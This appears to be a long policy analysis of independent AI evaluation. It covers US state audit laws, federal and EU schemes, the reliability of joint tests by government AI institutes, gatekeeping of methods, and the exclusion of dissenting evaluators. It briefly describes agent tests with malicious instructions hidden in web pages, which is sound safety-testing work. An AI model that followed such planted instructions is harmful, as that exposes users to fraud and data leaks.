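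Most of these arrangements have not started yet. California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Illinois's audits become compulsory on the same day. The first developers audited under Illinois law may therefore have to choose an auditor before California has designated any IVOs.

### What an audit is worth in court

Suppose an AI agent empties a small firm's bank account, and the firm sues the developer for carelessness. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, which CalMatters reproduces, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified the model. This was a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning the firm could have overturned it with evidence.

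The final law is much weaker. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. The clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", not to what the auditor found. It covers any audit that follows a standard identified under the law, whether or not an IVO carried it out, so designation might add little in court. The firm could also use the clause, for example if the developer had ignored an auditor's warning.

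Commissioning an audit is only weak evidence that a developer was careful. If 90% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones commissioned audits, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and learning that a developer had commissioned one would raise the probability that it was careful from 50% to only 60%. A favourable finding from the hypothetical evaluator with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it from 50% to 80%.

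An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California Assembly analysis, had a more ambitious definition of an IVO. It required expertise in judging whether AI systems "substantially exceed minimum compliance requirements". The final law requires expertise in assessing risks and choosing suitable measures and methods. Designation is therefore a judgement about the evaluator, and the agency must publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any AI system. Designation also doesn't give an IVO a right to test anyone's model.

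Connecticut's scheme may give companies more help in court, but how much is unclear. Kalkar and colleagues report that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That phrase could mean only that a jury hears about the verification, or it could mean that the court presumes something from it.

FastDemocracy (2026) reports that HB 5222 became Public Act 26-100 in May. The act replaced a substantially similar provision in another bill, SB 5, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026). The pilot is voluntary, and Fathom, which campaigned for the IVO model, says the state will set the safety standards. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes a four-year project in which companies can earn "seals of approval". The audit firm BABL AI gives 1 July 2027 as the start date under SB 5. A policy institute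 must then evaluate the programme and make recommendations.

### Registration without an entrance exam

California's registry will open by 1 January 2029. To join, an auditor must list the laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains no requirement that the agency test applicants. A registered auditor must assign people who are collectively competent for the job, but the agency would mostly learn of a breach through complaints.

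The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific. An auditor can't audit its own work or assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them move as soon as the audit ends. The law doesn't mention friendships like those METR disclosed, which would matter only if they counted as a "relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair" independence.

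Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. Accounting firms therefore have a simpler way into the market than nonprofits that specialise in AI, although accountants' professional rules do require competence.

The law applies only to a *covered AI audit*, which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California law requires it to publish would probably qualify, but a test of how well a model finds software flaws probably wouldn't. The registered auditor must report to the company any material gaps in the evidence or access it received, but it doesn't have to report them to the public.

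### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's law passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law applies to "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An annual auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements for the framework and related reports, including whether it follows the framework in practice. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe, so if a developer set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability far too high but applied it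 faithfully, the auditor could properly report substantial compliance.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to read those versions on its premises and take no notes. The audit report must describe the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

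Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the copy, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and their right to request the report is subject to the same redactions. The audit provisions don't give the auditor a right to object publicly, which METR does have under its October agreement with Anthropic.

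Only the attorney general can enforce the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is just 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a months-long audit costs $1 million or more, so the maximum fine for a first violation may be no higher than the price of a thorough audit, and bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fines.

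The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can hire a more lenient auditor the following year, and the act creates no body that could disqualify a careless one.

### Two federal proposals

Two proposals in Congress would base compulsory evaluation on federal licences. Neither was law in October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues last surveyed the field.

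| | FRONTIER AI Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Bill introduced in July | Discussion draft released in June |
| Who would license IVOs | Department of Commerce | CAISI, the government's AI testing centre |
| Frequency | Every six months | Every six months |
| Notable provision | CAISI would also develop evaluation standards | IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct |

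The immunity would reduce the cost of entering the market, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small evaluator. It would also prevent someone harmed by a model from suing an evaluator that had carelessly cleared it. Keeping evaluators careful would then depend more on the threat of losing their licence.

The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI. Under Illinois's approach, a developer could meet the state's requirements by following a designated federal law, provided that law required independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI supports using the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

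### Two European routes

The European Union treats evaluators of general-purpose models very differently from the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, the Code asks for independent external evaluations in addition to the developer's own. A developer can skip the external evaluations if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

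Under the Code, an external evaluator should have expertise in the particular risk, be skilled and experienced in testing models, and have good information security. The evaluator must also agree to protect confidential information. The Code doesn't require a licence or accreditation, so the developer is the first to judge who qualifies.

A *notified body*, by contrast, gets its status from a national authority, which can restrict, suspend or withdraw it. The authority checks that the body is competent and independent of the companies it assesses. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, some providers will need a notified body's certificate before they can sell a system. Providers of certain biometric systems, for example, will need one if they haven't fully followed the official technical standards. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants,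 providers will be able to assess their own systems. An evaluator under the Code has no comparable power to keep a model off the market.

EU law also offers a model for giving recognised outsiders a right to information. Kalkar and colleagues explain that under the Digital Services Act, researchers who want data from online platforms must show that their requests are "necessary for, and proportionate to," their research. A company can object and propose other data that would serve the same purpose. None of the three American states gives evaluators this kind of access unless a company has hired them.

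### The public statements of September

Besides these laws and proposals, several groups made public commitments or demands that have no legal force. One is the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. A company that broke its promise in the accord to work with an outside evaluator would be embarrassed but wouldn't violate any law.

In the same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the signatories urged companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted several evaluation groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff. These requests go further than SB 813,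 whose criteria cover conflicts and independence but don't mention the right to publish. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators, and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. The state's new laws leave both questions open.

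### Does legal status improve evaluations?

Supporters hope the law will set a common minimum standard. At a hearing on AB 1405, the chief executive of the Transparency Coalition said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal.

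Bennett was speaking for businesses that might have to pay for audits, and was commenting on an earlier draft. But Kalkar and colleagues, who favour independent verification, also say that the standards don't yet exist. AB 1405 sets useful minimum rules on conflicts of interest. It does much less to ensure competence, but buyers may still take a state registration number as a sign of quality.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Both effects are plausible, and a mandate probably helps most when a developer would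 otherwise refuse an audit, but may do harm when the developer was already cooperating.

Liability law can encourage audits without requiring them. State senator Jerry McNerney's original SB 813 would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care. This could have given companies a reason to seek demanding evaluators, but only if the state refused to recognise lenient ones. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, fears that developers will shop for lenient evaluators, as issuers shopped for favourable credit ratings before 2008.

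Legal protection makes shopping for a favourable audit more profitable. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit and a certificate would halve that chance. The certificate is worth $10 million on average, enough to pay for ten audits at $1 million each. With the error rates in the earlier example, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten would approve an unsafe model. The final version of SB 813 offers a much smaller reward, but it doesn't require developers to disclose every audit they commissioned.

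Continuity is a stronger argument for a legal duty. Kalkar and colleagues point out that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies. A chief executive who welcomes evaluators may leave, or change policy after a damaging report. In Illinois, the company would still be legally required to have an audit in either case, although the auditor might change.

The same researchers warn that a mandate without good institutional design can leave oversight open to capture, where the regulated companies shape the rules in their own interest. Companies have had a role in the new laws. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others.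 This doesn't prove capture, because the working groups must also include AI safety experts, and the Illinois amendments also addressed concerns from Republican senators and the state's emergency agency. The rules California's agency writes by 2028 will be a better test of capture, especially if they accept only methods that developers already use.

Legal status could also close the market to newcomers. Kalkar and colleagues note that there are few qualified evaluators, and that many of them are developers' staff or evaluators that developers already hire. If a licensing body demanded experience with unreleased models, only organisations that developers had already invited to evaluate such models could qualify. The risk is small in Illinois, which has no list of approved auditors. It is greater in Connecticut, with its limit of five, and would be greatest under the federal proposals, which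 combine licensing with compulsory use.

A shortage of licensed evaluators would also make it hard to punish a bad one. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If five developers each needed an assessment of that length twice a year, the work would take 110 team-weeks, enough to occupy more than two teams all year. If only two or three organisations held licences, withdrawing one licence could leave developers unable to get an evaluation the law required. The regulator would then have a strong reason to overlook poor work.

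## How method requirements affect reliability

California's agency will have to decide how far to prescribe methods in its criteria for recognised evaluators. If all evaluators run the same test in the same way, their results are easier to compare, and a careless evaluator has fewer chances to make mistakes. But if the test is poor, every evaluator who uses it will get the same misleading answer.

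### Getting the same answer and getting the right one

A result is *repeatable* if the same team gets it again, and *reproducible* if a different team gets it too. A test is *valid* if it measures what the evaluator claims it measures.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag task that two AI agents each failed in all ten attempts. The agents needed a file from the internet that opened normally in a web browser, but their test computer couldn't find its address, so the test environment was probably at fault. Another team using the same environment would very likely have seen the same failures. The result would have been repeatable and reproducible, but weak evidence about how well the agents could hack.

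### Three joint tests by government institutes

That task comes from the third joint test by the International Network of government AI institutes. The institutes ran the joint tests mainly to learn about methods and treated the models' scores as secondary.

| Joint test | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | Fourteen, in one benchmark | US, UK, Singapore |
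| February 2025, safeguards | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts, mostly seeking harmful help | Ten | Singapore, with checks by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed agents, A and B | 156 per language | Nine | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models, E and F | 119 hacking tasks | Not compared | UK, EU, Australia |

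In the pilot, all three institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with eight worked examples, and let it reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore nevertheless got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and logs and found that they had set different answer-length limits and used different software to extract the final number. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

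Agreeing on these details cut the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 6.5 points to 1.6, and gave a better count of the problems Llama could solve. It did not show that solving school problems is good evidence of mathematical reasoning in general. The institutes thought the benchmark was probably too easy to distinguish between the best models.

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for a reading test. The UK gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US let the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. If a rule had required everyone to use the UK's prompt, the gap of more than nine points would have disappeared, and all three institutes would have reported a score well below what the model could achieve.

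Under the Network's 2026 guide, evaluators may adapt prompts to each model when they want its best performance, but they should score all the answers in the same way.

### When everyone uses the same judge

Shared scoring can also be unreliable. In the February 2025 test, a third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in each language marked the same answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that repeat runs in English and Japanese were sufficiently consistent, but that the AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin.

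Most often, the tested model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested taking legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human marker thought it encouraged the user. If every evaluator had to use this judge, their results would agree more closely, but they would all be too lenient on such answers. The human marks aren't a perfect standard either, since most languages had few markers and some markers changed their minds on a second look.

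A fixed set of questions can also lose validity when used in another country. Some prompts tested whether models would help users break copyright. Canada's institute noted that T. S. Eliot's works had been out of copyright there since 2016, so a prompt about *The Waste Land* no longer tested what its writers intended.

The fraud and data-leak test of July 2025 shows the problem most clearly. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to commit fraud, or if it completed a harmless task while ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. On average, Agent A passed 46% of the tasks and Agent B passed 23%. On the data-leak tasks, Agent B's pass rate was about 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results found many cases in which the agents had failed to operate their tools. It concluded that the agents were less able to do harm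 in Farsi, not more careful, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. The institutes had applied the same scoring rule to all nine languages, which made the pass rates look comparable, but the Farsi rates partly reflected the agents' inability to operate their tools.

One AI judge in this test disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the judges.

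### Which settings changed the cybersecurity results

In the cybersecurity test, the institutes first agreed on a baseline. Each agent got ten attempts at every task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

Individual results were not very repeatable even at the baseline. On Intercode, the easier of the two benchmarks, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45.

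| What varied | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect: Model E solved about two-thirds of Intercode but only a tenth of the harder Cybench |
| Temperature (randomness in the model's choice of words), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
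| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Wording of the prompt | No significant effect |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect, but the agents used far more tokens |

The report's closing summary attributes the temperature effect to Model F, but the detailed results consistently show it in Model E. Seah and colleagues suggest that raising Model F's temperature had less effect because Model F ran with two further settings that excluded unlikely words. A rule that fixed only the temperature would therefore have appeared to treat the models equally without doing so.

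A sensible rule about token limits can quickly go out of date. Model E reached its token limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model was mostly repeating itself. An official standard based on this test might reasonably have set the limit at 2.5 million tokens. That would be far too low for some newer models, since performance in the UK AISI test mentioned earlier was still rising at 100 million.

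### How often researchers argue for validity

If shared methods don't guarantee validity, someone has to argue for it separately. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often researchers make that argument. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing found 2,189 candidates, and screening by an AI model reduced these to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, how it measured it and what its creators claimed.

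- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability or quality they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned a disputed idea, such as "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure (*construct validity*).

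Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's high score on AIME questions therefore doesn't show that it could solve similar problems with large, awkward numbers.

All these papers had passed expert review at a leading conference, but nearly half offered no evidence that their benchmarks were valid. Acceptance by the conference is therefore little reason to think a benchmark is valid, though the benchmarks without such evidence may still be. These counts depend on judgement. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

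### What a gate lets through and what it loses

A conference committee, a licensing body or a list of approved methods acts as a gate. Suppose that a gate receives 100 studies, of which 60 are sound, and passes 90% of the sound studies and 20% of the unsound ones. It then passes 54 sound studies and 8 unsound ones, so 87% of the studies that pass are sound. Readers who rely on the gate do much better than they would by trusting all 100 studies.

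Now suppose that ten of the sound studies use new methods, and the gate rejects seven of them because its rules don't list those methods or its reviewers don't trust them. This is *methodological gatekeeping*. The gate still passes 45 of the other 50 sound studies and eight unsound ones. With the three that use new methods, 56 studies pass, and 86% of them are sound.

| How the gate treats new methods | Studies passed | Share of these that are sound | Sound studies with new methods passed |
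|---|---|---|---|
| Like any others | 62 | 87% | 9 of 10 |
| With distrust | 56 | 86% | 3 of 10 |
| With distrust, when ten unsound studies also use new methods and all ten fail | 54 | 89% | 3 of 10 |

If we judge the gate only by the quality of the studies it passes, it looks almost the same in the first two rows and better in the third. The third row is a fair defence of caution, since new methods may well be wrong more often than old ones. But the gate still excludes seven of the ten sound studies that use new methods, and those seven may include the only ones that could detect a new kind of danger.

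The loss is visible only among the rejected studies. Six of the 38 rejected studies (16%) are sound when the gatekeeper treats all methods equally, compared with 12 of 44 (27%) when it distrusts new ones. A gatekeeper could therefore check its decisions by following up on the studies it rejected. Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) did something like this for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, by tracing where 680 papers the conference rejected in 2014 ended up and how often other researchers cited them.

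### Two committees, one set of papers

The pass rates in that example are invented, but NeurIPS has measured how consistent its peer review is. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In 2021, the committees didn't know which papers were in the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both sets of results.

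| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The random figure for 2021 comes from the average acceptance rate of 22.7%. If both committees accepted papers at that rate by lottery, exactly one of them would accept a given paper 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the time. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates reviewing noise at another conference, ICLR, tested its method on these experiments and closely reproduced the 2021 figure.

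By this measure, the gate in the invented example is more consistent than NeurIPS reviewing. Two independent copies of the gate would disagree on 23.6% of studies. Random decisions at the same pass rate, which is higher than NeurIPS's, would disagree on 47.1%, twice as many. If committees that approve AI evaluations are as noisy as NeurIPS committees, they will wrongly reject more sound studies than the gate in the example, wrongly pass more unsound ones, or both.

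Being more selective made the NeurIPS decisions more arbitrary. Two committees reviewed each paper. One set of committees would have given 29 papers a special presentation and the other set 25, but they agreed on only three. Each set also flagged about 20 papers for ethical review, and they agreed on only three. A regulator that tried to approve only the best methods might make similarly arbitrary decisions.

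NeurIPS reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, but also how interesting and important it is, which is a matter of taste. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. A review that considered only soundness should be more consistent, and one that only checked studies against a list of approved methods would be more consistent still. But reviewers can agree that a study used an approved method without testing whether the method is valid.

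### Alternatives to exclusion

*Preregistration* leaves evaluators free to choose their methods, but stops them from picking whichever prompt or scoring rule turns out to give the answer they want. After their pilot, the institutes discussed preregistration and agreeing on how to report negative results. A preregistered plan can still describe an invalid test, and following it too strictly can preserve a mistake. In the fraud and data-leak test, the first instructions to the AI judges listed only ways to fail, and the judges sometimes marked successes as failures. The institutes had to rewrite the instructions. Preregistration should therefore allow changes, as long as evaluators record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. In its guide, the Network already asks evaluators to keep such a record when they refine a test as they go.

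Evaluators can publish unplanned findings if they label them *exploratory*. The cybersecurity test involved about 35 comparisons between a changed setting and the baseline. If none of the changes had mattered and the institutes had tested each one separately at the usual 5% threshold, they could have expected one or two to look significant by chance. They used a more cautious statistical model, and the temperature effect on Model E is large and plausible, but it would still be sensible to call the effect exploratory until another team finds it on new tasks. The label takes little effort and lets others see a finding that a rule accepting only planned findings would have excluded.

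Neither remedy helps when a method that once worked stops working. An approving body could address this by giving each method an expiry date. Approval might lapse after a year unless someone showed that the tasks still distinguished between the best models, that the test environment still worked and that raising the token limit no longer improved scores. The Network's guide covers part of this by advising evaluators of leading models to check whether a benchmark has become too easy. Frequent changes to methods would make progress harder to track, so evaluators would need to run the old and new versions side by side at least once.

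The most direct alternative to a gate is to publish everything that is safe to publish, with a grade for how much confidence it deserves. The NeurIPS results support this approach. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, could mark a decision as borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting a borderline decision as a disagreement with the neighbouring one, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, so many of the disagreements came from forcing close calls into a yes or a no.

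Grades are more useful when they come with reasons. In the third row of the gate example, the gate rejects 46 studies, of which 12 are sound. Suppose a publisher released these 46 under two labels. "New method, not yet validated" would cover 17 studies, of which seven (41%) are sound. "Known method, faults found" would cover 29, of which five (17%) are sound. A researcher with time to check only a few rejected studies could start with the first group, where a larger share is sound.

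A publisher also needs a way to describe unfamiliar methods so that readers can compare them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers a common list of what to describe, such as the task, the exact system, the scoring and the analysis, without prescribing how to do any of them. Governments haven't even settled how uniform reports should be. According to the Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members agree that evaluators should state their uncertainties explicitly, but participants in its discussions couldn't agree on how flexible report templates should be.

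A weakness of grading results is that journalists and advertisers can leave the grades out. Some decisions, such as whether a developer may release a model, also need a yes or a no. For these, a regulator can set a minimum grade for the evidence it relies on without stopping anyone from publishing results below it. If the regulator later decides the minimum was wrong, it can go back to the results it excluded.

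## What is lost and gained by excluding dissenting evaluators

A recognition process biased against new methods also excludes the people who use them. A *dissenting evaluator* differs from the recognised group in methods, risk priorities or conclusions. Some dissenters are wrong, and answering them takes time that evaluators could spend testing models. Each extra evaluator with inside access also adds to the risk of leaks. But when all the recognised evaluators make the same mistake, a dissenter is most likely to notice it.

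### Exclusion without a ban

A developer can exclude an evaluator without forbidding its work, by no longer inviting it. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, who had worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, doesn't solve this. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects that the standard can't stop an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing its current evaluation.

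Evaluators that depend least on invitations from developers are the most free to dissent. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone speaking for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, wrote that being "blackballed" by developers would be a pity but would not threaten the organisation's existence.

Other critics never get access. Adan and colleagues describe an audit in which Georgia Tech and Google Research measured cultural bias in medical language models. The researchers drew knowledge of herbal remedies from ten African countries out of published papers and World Health Organization guidelines. Adan and colleagues found no African institution that had used the models or tools, and no author affiliated with an African institution. A pharmacist in one of those countries who thought the papers misdescribed local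 practice could probably have objected only after publication.

Eligibility rules can favour established evaluators. A requirement for a compliance department, for example, would shut out a two-person consultancy however good its tests were. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting small evaluators submit detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead, and reserving part of their proposed levy for grants to new entrants.

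Lawmakers can also decide in advance which risks evaluators will assess. Of the American measures surveyed by Kalkar and colleagues, only Illinois's law and the two federal proposals would require developers to use an outside evaluator, and all three concentrate on catastrophic risks. A bill in Ohio would let evaluators choose which risks to assess, but its licence is voluntary, so a specialist in hiring discrimination could earn one without any developer having to give her access.

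Finally, an evaluator may have an invitation, access and a licence, but find that the developer's *employees are afraid to speak*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

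The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to mean leaking company secrets, which he denies doing.

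Korbak says OpenAI gave his contact with evaluators as its reason, but he believes the real reason was that he had been warning for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni also called the stated grounds a pretext. CNBC slightly simplifies Korbak's view when it reports that both men blamed their contact with evaluators.

OpenAI denies this. In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the three what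 this further breach was.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides may be partly right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator could easily share a document without permission, and the company could punish them more severely for it if they are also a critic.

The damage to evaluators depends little on the answer. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid, and Balesni said some worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, but the fear is plausible. Employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations are safe, so cautious employees will avoid them all. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, without discussing the case.

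Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, since OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors in November. It is harder to know whether OpenAI's staff talk to METR as openly as before.

### The monoculture argument

Silencing sources matters more if evaluators already think alike and look in the same places, as Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology suspect they do. Their *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often belong to the same professional and social networks and share "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues, who relay this argument, conclude that this entanglement could produce an ideological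 "monoculture" in which evaluators scrutinise developers, and each other, less well.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and found that many share staff or funders with AI companies and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI catastrophes. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member, previously worked at OpenAI, at a research centre funded by the movement and at one of the movement's charities. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to draw the map, which he calls incomplete.

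His map shows shared careers and money, which makes shared mistakes more likely but doesn't prove them. Someone may leave a company because they disagree with it. At least one Forum member, CDT, is also publicly arguing that the field is too uniform.

Another dissenter comes from the community that worries about extinction. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations take the burden of proof off the companies. If outsiders must show that a model is dangerous before anyone stops it, a model that nobody has had time to test properly goes ahead. The paper favours giving evaluation less money and attention, and perhaps ending it. This disagreement is much deeper than any dispute about token limits. But the dissenter and the evaluators agree about which danger matters most, so their disagreement doesn't answer the charge that evaluators neglect other harms.

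### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a focus on catastrophe puts the developers' agenda ahead of harms that are already common. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of an AI-enabled disaster that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion of damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants would fall well short of that threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a similar warning in the CDT paper that such proposals may miss civil rights harms. Bogen had earlier helped to show that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes.

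Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in this, because two of them organise a project that tests AI in everyday use and would benefit if the law required more such tests. That doesn't make them wrong about the laws, and anyone can check their claims against the text.

People who defend the focus on catastrophe usually start from the size of the harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths, and society can't learn from its mistakes if the first one is irreversible. They can also argue that courts and regulators already deal with discrimination and faulty products, while very few people can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in Virginia that gives this view some support. Respondents found independent verifiers useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing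 oversight was inadequate.

There is also some evidence that worry about AI catastrophe does not displace worry about immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. However, staffing two projects is harder for a small evaluator than worrying about two risks is for a member of the public.

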